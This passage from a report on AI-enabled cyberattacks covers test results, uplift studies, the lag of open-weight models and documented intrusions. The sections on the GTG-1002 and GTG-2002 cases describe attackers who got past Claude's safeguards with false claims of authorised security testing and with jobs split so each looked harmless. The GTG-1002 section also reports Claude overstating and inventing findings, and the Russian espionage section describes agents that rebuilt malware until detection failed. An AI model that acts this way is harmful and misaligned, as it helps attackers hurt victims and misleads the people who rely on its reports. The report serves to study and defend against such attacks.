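In the tests AISI reported in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

Ten attempts give only a rough idea of a model's true success rate. Wilson's method, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a success rate, gives a 95% interval of about 31% to 83% for 6 successes in 10 and about 11% to 60% for 3 in 10. These intervals overlap so much that the results on "The Last Ones" do not show which model is better. Even GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 on Zero Energy are consistent with a true rate as low as 76%. The intervals cover only repeated attempts on the same network, and a model might do much better or worse on a different one.

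A single success is enough for some purposes. No model had finished "The Last Ones" before April 2026, so the first completion showed that a model could run a long attack by itself, whatever its exact success rate. An attacker who can make ten attempts may also need only one to work. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. On a real network, though, the attempts would not be independent, because a failed one could alert the victim.

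Models improved quickly after that. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 had nearly completed all of "The Last Ones", according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every attempt at Zero Energy, which suggests that this newer range is much harder, although AISI says it can't say exactly how much.

### Tests on real software and beside people

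FrontierCyber, a benchmark from the security laboratory Irregular, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Some challenges require the model to find a new vulnerability, and others to exploit a known one in a realistic set-up. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%), according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* adds that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited several zero-days that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed, some in widely used software.

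Despite the Zero Energy result, GPT-6 Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges in the same tests unsolved. It solved none of the seven in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. In OpenAI's own tests, however, the model combined several flaws to take control of a hardened operating system. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" covers many different levels of protection.

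*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the American consultancy Booz Allen, draws a more sweeping conclusion from the company's own index of complete attacks. It states that a leading model can independently carry out every stage of an attack on a real network. Booz Allen has an interest in this conclusion, because it sells security services to the US government and its report urges the United States to speed up work on AI for both attack and defence. The independent evidence fits better with the report's other point that testing a model by itself understates the risk, because an attacker uses the model with a scaffold and tools.

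Comparisons with human professionals make these scores easier to interpret. In the ARTEMIS study of December 2025, AI agents and professional penetration testers searched the same live university network for flaws, and the best agent did at least as well as most of the professionals. The results of such a study depend on which people took part and how much time everyone had. The network's owner has also agreed to the testing, so participants don't have to avoid detection.

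People and models can also work together. In the summer of 2026, AISI used frontier models to look for mistakes in the set-up of its own cloud systems. The models found some, and the methods that involved AISI's engineers more gave clearer and more useful results. A skilled attacker may therefore achieve more with a model than its best fully automatic score indicates.

### Whether AI helps beginners

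Time horizons and ranges do not directly measure uplift, the difference AI makes to an attacker. AISI did not measure how much the models in the Zero Energy test could help a human attacker. To measure uplift, researchers would need to randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results.

There are few controlled trials of this kind for hacking, and the studies that come closest lack a suitable comparison group. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed one person with a background in systems engineering but no hacking experience, who used an AI tool on five competition challenges. The novice solved four, and the study compared their times and numbers of attempts with those of the competition's entrants. But the novice was also the researcher, and nobody knows how many challenges they would have solved without AI.

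*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) studied more people, at a university-level contest. Every participant in the study had access to an AI assistant, and AI agents attempted the same challenges alone on a separate scoreboard. This design allows a comparison between people who had AI help and agents that had no human help, but it can't show how well the people would have done without the assistant.

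A trial in biology shows what the missing evidence on hacking would look like, and why test scores are a poor substitute for it. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) compared novices with and without access to language models, working in a real laboratory. The models did not significantly raise the share of people who completed the main set of tasks, although people who had them tended to get further. So few people in either group finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit.

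The result may not carry over to hacking. Laboratory experiments depend on manual work that a chatbot can't do for the user, whereas a coding agent can run the commands itself. A beginner might therefore gain much more from AI in hacking than in biology, but a trial is still needed to test this.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Developers can monitor and restrict models they run on their own servers, but they lose that control over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The delay before open-weight models match the best closed ones therefore gives defenders some time to prepare.

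AISI measures how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding a closed model with a similar score and comparing the two release dates. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The table gives the results for two Chinese models and the price of a full run on a range.

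| Open-weight model | Short tasks | "The Last Ones" | Cost of a 100-million-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | $1.19 |

The same run cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. DeepSeek V4-Pro's runs were very cheap but also got less far, so the price of an attempt can mislead. It is fairer to compare two models on tasks that both solve every time. On such tasks, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. All these figures use the developers' advertised prices, and someone who runs an open-weight model on other machines may pay more or less.

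AISI regards its ranges as weaker evidence of the gap than its short tasks, because it has few ranges. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Later in July, AISI and CAISI tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. In October the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap had not necessarily widened again since July, because different tests can produce different estimates.

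The gap also doesn't predict when open-weight models will catch up with any particular closed one. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps that AISI had recorded. AISI warned that open-weight models might not repeat those jumps on the same 4 to 7 month delay, which would mean between August and November.

### What a range without defenders cannot show

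"The Last Ones" has no one watching the network and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Zero Energy added automatic protection on its machines, but no person or AI system investigated warnings or responded to the attack. AISI announced in May that it was adding active defences to its tests, but the results it had published by early December did not yet include a range with a team of defenders.

A range without defenders doesn't measure how well a model avoids detection. The model can try one idea after another for 15 hours, and its failed attempts use up only time and tokens. On a monitored network, any failed attempt might lead someone to disconnect a machine or change the passwords the attacker has stolen, so the outcome depends heavily on how well the attacker hides. As an invented example, suppose each of 32 steps independently had a 5% chance of alerting someone who would then stop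 the attack. The attacker would finish about 19% of the time (0.95³²). If the chance were 1% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time.

Zero Energy therefore can't show whether a model would avoid detection, keep its access when someone tried to remove it, or cause real damage to a working company. It also can't show how a model would react to an opponent who adapts. Some competitions do include such an opponent, but in them the model defends rather than attacks. Anthropic has entered Claude in contests where it defends a network, alongside competing human teams, against human attackers who look for weaknesses in its strategy and change their methods to exploit them.

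A simulated network can also be harder to attack than a real one. Zero Energy is small and has no cloud services, forgotten old systems or employees to deceive, any of which can give an attacker a way in. The test's lack of defenders is also fairly realistic for the many small organisations that have nobody watching their networks at night or at weekends.

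## Documented attacks that used AI

Attackers were using AI on real victims well before any model could complete a cyber range, but most of that use was modest. Microsoft has observed that malicious users mainly use language models to produce text, code or media, for instance to draft a deceptive email or debug a malicious program, and still choose the targets and decide what to deploy themselves. In the summer of 2025, investigators also began to publish cases in which an AI agent worked inside the victims' networks.

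Many of the detailed accounts come from AI developers, which can read an attacker's prompts and the model's responses. But developers see little of what happens outside their own services, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic said the cases it released in September 2026 were the most notable and novel it had found, not typical misuse. Published cases therefore show what some attackers have done with AI, but not how common such attacks are.

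### Data extortion in the summer of 2025

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data and then demanded money to keep it private. Anthropic calls this attacker GTG-2002, where GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for attackers it has caught abusing AI. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

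Claude Code first scanned thousands of remote-access systems to find vulnerable ones and sorted the results by country and technology. Once the attacker was inside a network, Claude Code identified the important machines, collected passwords and advised on how to get further into the network. It also wrote malicious software. It then copied and organised the victims' data, including bank details, patient records and defence documents subject to US export controls.

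The attacker threatened to publish the data Claude had taken, but did not encrypt any data as a ransomware gang would. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to work out how much to demand from each victim. It then wrote ransom notes that cited the victim's financial figures and the regulators who might get involved. The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, with deadlines of 48 to 72 hours. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid. It banned the accounts, began building a detector for this kind of activity and gave technical details to its partners.

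It is hard to establish how much the criminal still did by hand. The criminal wrote standing instructions with preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing, but Anthropic says that Claude still made tactical and strategic decisions, such as how to get into a network and which data to take. Jacob Klein, head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, went further and told The Verge that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end", according to OODA Loop's *Vibe hacking is now a top AI threat*. Three months later, Anthropic wrote that people in this case had remained "very much in the loop". The sample instructions and ransom notes in the August report are simulations, so outsiders can't use them to decide which description is more accurate.

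### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's later report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), compares the extortion case with a more automated one. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

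The operators had built software that divided each attack into small technical jobs and handed them to several copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself, and the operators claimed to work for security companies that were testing defences. The table shows how people and the model shared the work.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once and looked for weaknesses | Chose the targets |
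| Entry | Found flaws, wrote exploits and, after approval, used them | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Spread | Collected login details, worked out what each one opened, and moved to other machines | Reviewed the stolen logins and authorised access to especially sensitive systems |
| Theft | Searched databases, sorted the contents by intelligence value and documented the results | Approved the final choice of what to take |

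Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, and gives two examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an exploit and getting in, and a person spent two to ten minutes on review. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. People did between 1% and 14% of the work in these examples, measured by time. That is a little below the 10 to 20% that Anthropic estimates for the whole campaign, which also included choosing targets and setting up the operation.

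The model also slowed the attackers down by often overstating its findings and sometimes inventing them. It reported login details that did not work and presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The operators had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Still, they gained access to some of the targets they most wanted, and there are signs that they passed that access on to other teams for longer-term spying.

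Security researchers outside Anthropic doubted parts of this account when it appeared. The company had named no victims and published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that others could look for in their own records. It also first announced that activity peaked at thousands of requests per second, then had to correct this to thousands of requests, made at a rate of several per second.

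This pace rules out a person typing each request, but it doesn't show how many of the decisions the model made, because an ordinary script can also send several requests a second. Anthropic nevertheless argues that the pace proves the model was working autonomously. The text of the exchanges would show how much the model decided, but only Anthropic has it. The company told affected organisations and the authorities what it had found, and it did publish technical traces for several of the attackers it described in September 2026.

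### A zero-day that criminals developed with AI

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported the first zero-day exploit that Google believed an attacker had developed with AI. The exploit used a flaw in a popular open-source, web-based tool for administering computer systems. It let someone who already had a valid password skip the second login check, such as a code sent to a phone. Well-known criminal groups were working together and planned to use it on many victims at once.

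Google told the tool's developers about the flaw, and thinks this may have stopped the attack before it started. There are no known victims. People had chosen the aim and planned the campaign, and nothing suggests that AI would have run the rest.

Google Threat Intelligence Group concluded with high confidence that the criminals had used an AI model to help find the flaw and exploit it. The group based this on the exploit itself, a short program with far more explanatory comments than a criminal would normally write, a tidy textbook layout and an invented severity score. Google never saw the criminals' exchanges with a model, and it does not believe the model was its own Gemini.

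The signs are much stronger evidence that a model wrote the program than that it discovered the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the program. Google also argues that the flaw was a logic error, a mistaken assumption about what to trust, and that language models spot such errors better than older automatic tools do. That makes discovery by AI plausible, but skilled people find logic errors too.

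### Russian espionage in Ukraine and Europe

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes hacking operations in which agents did far more than write exploits. The company disrupted these operations between December 2025 and August 2026. The hackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its more powerful Fable and Mythos models.

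One of the attackers, GTG-20006, appears to spy for the Russian state. Anthropic infers this from the attacker's methods and targets, and from an operator who spoke Russian. It says its findings are consistent with public reports that tie the attacker to Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The targets included ministries, intelligence bodies, embassies, think tanks and defence companies, most of them in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

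The attackers used AI at every stage. It surveyed email and remote-access systems and compiled lists of people to deceive. It set up and ran much of the phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up access) and watched for victims who were fooled. In some networks it ran commands, gathered passwords and moved between machines under a person's direction. Afterwards it extracted and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data.

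When security products start detecting a piece of malware, its programmers normally have to produce a new version, which used to slow spies down. GTG-20006 also automated this work, using agents that noticed when its malware was detected and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Anthropic infers that attackers can now, "at least in theory", get around new detection rules faster than defenders can write them.

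People made each targeting decision and otherwise mostly stepped in to improve the instructions that drove the automated work. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and stole the complete development software for a drone's vision system. It spent several days taking that software apart, and learned about the maker's suppliers and an unannounced product. It took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. It also broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels, to reach travellers connected with Ukraine.

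CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* reports that the campaign hit more than 20 organisations, but Anthropic counted organisations targeted, including some that came up only in planning or reconnaissance. Microsoft had published its own report on the hotel Wi-Fi method in July, which supports part of Anthropic's account.

### Data theft by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

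ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals large amounts of data and threatens to leak it unless the owner pays. Anthropic found several clusters of activity by people it suspects are affiliates, and tracks them together as GTG-50014. The attackers had different tools and habits but used much the same methods. They chose victims opportunistically, starting from any password or access key that worked.

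AI made it easy to search for keys and other secrets that developers had accidentally left in their apps. One French-speaking operator ran an automated search for them through 1.8 million Android apps. Most of this operator's confirmed breaches began with a key from that search or from a similar search aimed at programmers' accounts.

After getting in, the criminals gave the AI a general goal, such as finding customer data. The agent explored the system, wrote and ran its own scripts, summarised what it had found and tried again until it was done. According to Anthropic, the operators often did not understand the systems they were stealing from. They left the details to the agent and made the business decisions themselves, such as whom to extort and what to sell.

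In the most automated of these thefts, the attackers broke into a company that provides software over the internet and used its systems to take data from about 200 of its customers. They also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which let a program act as a user who has already signed in, for more than 40 corporate networks. That took around 34 hours, and Anthropic says that AI agents did nearly all the work. In another breach, the attackers went from one developer's stolen token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

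The attackers stole over a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to press for a ransom. At an airline, they got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They also claimed they could control electric-car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers, but Anthropic reports this only as their claim. During several intrusions, they stole keys to AI services and used them to run further attacks at the victims' expense.

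### A group that automated the search for zero-days

Anthropic's third detailed case covers both the search for flaws and the attacks that follow. GTG-10007 was a group of Chinese speakers, probably based in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations. Two members were computing undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking at another. Anthropic describes a wider team pursuing several lines of work in parallel, though some news reports, including CyberScoop's, attribute the search for zero-days to the undergraduates alone.

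The group had Claude look for flaws in security products and network equipment around the clock. The procedure was similar to the one defenders use, but it ended with a working exploit instead of a report. One such workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

In its laboratory, the group confirmed several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product. It also produced working exploits for several families of equipment, then tried to use exploits on the same kinds of equipment at government organisations in several countries.

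Other agents handled reconnaissance. A lead agent split the work among many subagents, and saved notes let the agents resume a campaign where it had stopped. Thirteen more agents ran on a schedule and gathered public material about foreign armed forces without supervision. People built and maintained the system and read its results. They also took over once an intrusion was under way, but only against victims in China.

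The known thefts are small compared with the size of the programme. The group stole students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also reached a retailer's live systems and showed that it could change them. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group may still have the exploits.

### More than 1,200 websites for $5,000

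In a later set of attacks, the attackers left their control panels for Cairn, a free tool that coordinates AI agents, open to the internet. Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, began finding the panels around 2 October 2026 and watched some of the attacks through them as they happened.

The busiest user was a Chinese-speaking hacker who started on 25 September by targeting online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the hacker's instructions totaled fewer than 100 Chinese characters. The hacker chose the targets and outlined some preferred tactics, and the agents did nearly everything else. The agents appeared to run on a mix of Claude Code and models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

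By mid-October the agents had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites and had succeeded at more than 100 companies. A successful break-in typically took about 23 hours. In one, the agents found no weakness in a large company's main application, so they searched for related systems, found a side entrance that looked forgotten, and got in after hours of trial and error. Fagerland, who has worked in security for almost thirty years, thought this was well beyond what an amateur with ready-made tools could do.

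The evidence is stronger than for most cases because Reuters examined the hacker's Cairn records, identified victims and asked them for comment. The farm equipment maker Deere confirmed an incident but had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hacker had accessed a separate site that held only product support information. The engine manufacturer Cummins was investigating a site run by an outside supplier. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker took, and the companies' replies suggest that some of the hundred breaches affected only peripheral systems.

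Other Cairn users had clearer criminal aims. One stole a large collection of credit card data, and another tried to have agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. Fagerland's own account, *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), links more than 20 open panels to probable malicious use. It also mentions many that seemed to belong to legitimate security testers, so Fagerland had to judge which users were criminals by their targets and behaviour. Cairn's author has said the tool was not designed for attacks.

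Similar cases soon followed. In September, Gambit Security, an Israeli company, described a series of attacks in which AI agents helped criminals breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 card records. In November, Zorz (2026), in *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework*, reported that Chinese-speaking attackers had used the framework, Cairn, against at least 19 organisations and gained access or data at 10.

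In October, an attacker used an AI model to attack OpenCode, a coding platform. Its founder described two days of non-stop attempts. Forlini (2026), in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks*, reports that the attacker got into the accounts of 1.4% of OpenCode's users and that some people lost as much as $1,700.

### An internet provider breached in minutes

*Threat actors use AI-assisted framework to target Linux systems* (Maniath and Jasmin, 2026), which Microsoft published on 1 December 2026, investigates an attack on an unnamed internet provider. The attack began on a server that ran one of the provider's web applications. About seven minutes after the first command that investigators could recover, the attacker was looking up subscribers' names, addresses and phone numbers. Within 13 minutes the attacker had also planted remote-control programs on three more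 servers, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026).

The attacker was still collecting data while spreading to other servers and setting up ways to communicate with them. Failures hardly slowed the attack. When a login, tool or connection failed, the attacker changed something and tried again. When the servers could not connect directly to the outside, the attacker found a workaround within minutes.

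The attack is linked to AI because the servers had communicated with a machine that hosted the control page of CyberStrikeAI, a tool that coordinates AI agents for authorised security tests. Microsoft concludes that the attacker controlled a copy of the tool, but adds that this "doesn't show how each action was performed" or how the person and the AI divided the work. Quick adjustment after each failure fits an AI agent, but a skilled person with prepared scripts can also work fast. The seven-minute figure also excludes any reconnaissance before the first recovered command.

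Anthropic could count the human approvals in the GTG-1002 campaign because it had the attackers' conversations with its model. Microsoft could time the intrusion at the internet provider almost to the minute, but it can't say whether a person chose the target or what any person decided after that. ThreatRoundup's *AI-Assisted Intruders Hit an ISP's Subscriber Data in Seven Minutes* (2026) notes that Microsoft stops short of calling the attack fully autonomous.

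Microsoft suspects that attackers used similar tools in seven other intrusions. Industrial Cyber Brief's *Microsoft links AI-driven attacks to ISP and rail provider intrusions* (2026) lists the victims as a government organisation, a retailer, a telecommunications and payments company, a national rail operator, a business school, a university and a web-hosting company. Microsoft could not definitively trace the intrusions to one attacker.

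In October, The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) had already covered the security company TrendAI's analysis of the tool's use in Japan. ThreatBook, which had acquired CyberStrikeAI in September, discontinued it in late November because of the abuse. Discontinuing it may have little effect, since the attacker in the internet provider case had replaced it with a modified version of a different tool on the same machine in the month before Microsoft's report.

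### What the attacks have in common

These attacks varied widely in speed. The internet provider lost control of subscriber records in minutes and a ShinyHunters victim lost its cloud systems in three hours, whereas the Cairn agents needed most of a day for each successful break-in. A good human hacker might well have broken into any one site faster, but the agents had the advantage of being able to work on many sites at once, without sleep or supervision.

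With AI, one person can attack many organisations. GTG-2002, an operation run mostly by one person, reached 17 organisations in a month. In the spring of 2026, a lone French-speaking activist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, targeted 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14. The activist also built a search engine that let people look up individuals linked to a political movement by name, and filled it with tens of millions of rows of stolen and leaked data. This would once have needed a team of programmers as well as hackers.

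Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The cases partly support this. They clearly show that an attack now takes fewer people, and the ShinyHunters affiliates apparently stole from systems they did not understand. But several of the attackers were not beginners. GTG-1002 was well resourced and professionally organised, GTG-20006 probably belongs to an experienced intelligence service, and at least one member of GTG-10007 had worked in the security industry. Nobody knows how much any of the attackers would have achieved without AI, so the cases don't establish how much it helped them.

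The techniques were mostly old. Attackers used stolen passwords, phishing, unpatched equipment and services carelessly left open to the internet, and GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on free testing tools. Some of the flaws were new, such as those GTG-10007 found and one the French activist exploited on at least four websites, but Anthropic saw no operation that depended on an entirely new kind of attack. Multi-factor authentication and prompt patching therefore still block many of the methods these attackers used.

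What has changed most is the cost. Fagerland put the Cairn hacker's bill at roughly $5,000 in tokens, or about $50 for each successful break-in. An attack pays when

p × V > c

where p is the chance of success, V is what a successful break-in earns and c is the cost of an attempt. With 1,200 attempts and 100 successes, c was about $4 and p about 1 in 12, so V had to be only a little over $50 to cover the tokens. The sum leaves out the hacker's own time, the trouble of turning a break-in into money and the risk of arrest. Even so, at that price it can make sense to attack a small shop that no skilled criminal would have spent a day on. Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, told Forlini that this "fundamentally changes the economics of exploitation".

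In nearly every case where the evidence shows who decided what, people picked the targets or the kind of target, judged the results and worked out how to profit from them. More automation did not always mean more harm. Anthropic notes that in several of its most serious cases a person directed every step, while the Cairn agents, which ran almost unattended, got into at least one site that held only product support pages.

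## What the counts of attacks and banned accounts show

Two public datasets give a wider view of AI misuse than individual cases can. One is Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts, and the other is security writer Daniel Miessler's ledger of published attacks that involved AI. Both show a sharp rise in serious misuse, though some of the rise may come from how people found and chose the cases.

### The 832 banned accounts

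Anthropic banned the accounts between March 2025 and March 2026, after its automated safeguards or its investigators found them. It banned other accounts for hacking in the same period, but Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to show which techniques the attacker had used. They summarised each account's activity and matched the techniques in the summary to ATT&CK. This gave them 13,873 observations, covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics in the edition of ATT&CK then in use.

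Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67.3%) used Claude to develop malware, and 64.7% used it to disguise files or code to evade security products. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to spread inside a victim's network.

About 80% of the attackers in the study used Claude Code, but this may overstate the share of all attackers with access to Claude who prefer a coding agent. An agent that runs commands leaves a fuller record than a short chat does, so its users may have been more likely to meet the study's requirement for detail.

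### A risk score that adds

Guru and colleagues also gave each account a score from 0 to 100, which has three parts.

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear malicious intent, technical skill, intelligence about the attacker, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model that is able to help with the request; access through an API or a coding agent |
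| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential harm |

"Vulnerability" here refers to how far the AI service lends itself to misuse, not to a flaw in the victim's software.

Security teams traditionally multiply these three quantities, so the product is zero if any of them is zero. That works for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack needs all three. Guru and colleagues instead wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, including those where one part is missing or unclear. Suppose someone openly sets out to write malware and gets a working program from Claude, but nobody has seen it used. With invented scores of 30, 30 and 0, the product is zero and the sum is 60. The product would also be zero for an inexperienced user who accidentally makes an exploit that spreads by itself, because the user had no intent.

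Adding the scores gives a total that doesn't predict whether an attack will work. The total can also hide large differences, since three middling scores of 20 add up to 60 too.

The average account scored 46.8, and the 54 that used Claude to spread inside a network averaged 56.4. No other technique predicted a high score as well. The scoring method may partly explain this link, because an intrusion in progress also tends to earn points for impact. Attackers' skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28), and the least skilled used about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

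### The rise from 33.5% to 56.1%

The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the study period to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues conclude that attackers are becoming more dangerous, and point to a modest shift in what attackers asked for. For example, requests to identify accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%.

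Most accounts rated "medium or higher" are medium. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), an annual study by the American telecoms company, used 793 accounts from the first 11 months of Anthropic's data, and fewer than 1% of them were high or critical. When most accounts are in two neighbouring categories, a small rise in the typical score can move many of them from the lower category to the higher one. The score also depends on what the model can do, so an attacker who makes the same request to a better model may score higher. The danger has increased in that case, but the attackers haven't necessarily changed.

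Better detection could have the same effect. Guru and colleagues accept that it may have contributed, without estimating how much. The odds that a banned account is medium risk or higher depend on two things:

observed odds = true odds × (detection rate for riskier accounts / detection rate for low-risk accounts)

The observed odds rose by a factor of about 2.5, from about 0.50 (33.5 to 66.5) to about 1.28 (56.1 to 43.9). If Anthropic became 2.5 times as good at catching the riskier accounts, relative to the others, that could explain the whole rise without any change among attackers. An improvement that large would be surprising, but a smaller one could explain part of the rise.

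The study also states that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but a change in the makeup of a selected group of accounts can't establish it.

### A ledger of 289 published attacks

Miessler's ledger, *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), listed 289 attacks from January 2023 to 17 November 2026. Each entry is one operation that an AI developer, a security company, a government or the press has described. It receives one of three grades:

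- **Confirmed** (146 attacks): the developer, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence such as recovered prompts or malware that calls a language model.
- **Strong** (110): a credible security company or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code.
- **Suspected** (33): AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin or second-hand, or comes from the attacker's own claims.

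The grades describe the evidence for AI use. The ledger separately records how much the AI did. In the table, "AI did attack work" covers attacks that the AI ran alone or semi-autonomously.

| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | AI only assisted a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 27 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) | 67 |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) | 98 |

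The number of attacks in which AI carried out attack steps grew sixfold from 2025 to 2026, while the number in which it only assisted grew by about half. This fits the tests and published cases, which also show agents becoming much more capable over that time. But editors and security companies may also have lost interest in criminals who only ask a chatbot for help. If they publish fewer of those cases, the automated share would rise even if the actual mix of attacks stayed the same.

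The ledger includes deepfake fraud, in which criminals imitate someone's voice or face to get money, as well as hacking. All five entries for 2023 involve faked voices or faces. Some of these crimes don't involve exploiting a software flaw or breaking into a network, so the total isn't a count of AI-assisted intrusions. Including them also enlarges the group in which AI "only assisted", which makes automation look rarer than it is among actual intrusions.

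Only 57 of the attacks have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and the remaining 31 are known only through an incident database. A developer's statement about its own records is enough for an attack to get the top grade, "confirmed". This is reasonable, since often nobody else has those records, but it means that an outsider may not have checked a confirmed case.

### Why neither dataset measures how common attacks are

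Anthropic's study includes only attackers who used Claude, were caught and left enough detail behind, so it can't include someone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine. The ledger includes only attacks that were discovered, linked to AI and published. Neither dataset has a usable denominator, such as the number of people who attack with AI or the total number of attacks.

A single publication can also noticeably change the ledger's count. Five of its 27 entries for 2024 are state-linked groups that used ChatGPT, and OpenAI and Microsoft disclosed all five together. If the companies had not disclosed them, the year's count would have been almost a fifth lower, even if the same attacks had taken place.

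The publishers have their own reasons for choosing what to release. Security companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, so a striking case is good advertising. AI developers may want to show that they catch criminals, but a long list of crimes committed with their product is embarrassing. The published cases are therefore not a random sample, though this doesn't make any particular case false. It is hard to say whether together they overstate or understate the problem.

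Miessler (2026), in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, admits that the ledger has missed some attacks and got others wrong. Miessler also keeps an index of open-source tools that coordinate AI agents for hacking. Of the 154 tools listed in November, 14 had turned up in real attacks by 26 groups. Criminals may have ignored the other 140, or used some without anyone noticing.

### Why late-stage use looks rare

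Many published attacks involve agents spreading inside a network, but only 6.5% of the banned accounts used Claude to do this. The two findings are compatible because companies publish their most remarkable cases, whereas Anthropic's study also covers ordinary misuse. Still, 6.5% of 832 is 54 accounts, and one account can do a great deal of damage, as the 2025 extortion campaign showed.

The study also covers a different period, ending in March 2026, so it leaves out the Cairn attacks, the breach of the internet provider, and much of the year in which the ledger's automated cases multiplied.

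Anthropic also sees only part of what an attacker does. A criminal who has Claude write a malicious program and then uses it by hand counts as a malware developer, even if the program later spreads through a hospital's computers. Others may switch to a different model once they are inside a network. And if Anthropic bans an account while its owner is still preparing an attack, any later stages won't appear in Anthropic's records.

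The number of techniques an account used doesn't show how much of an attack was automated, because the count is the same whether a person or an agent chooses each step. GTG-1002 had the maximum risk score of 100, although some low-risk accounts used more techniques.

### How investigators infer AI use

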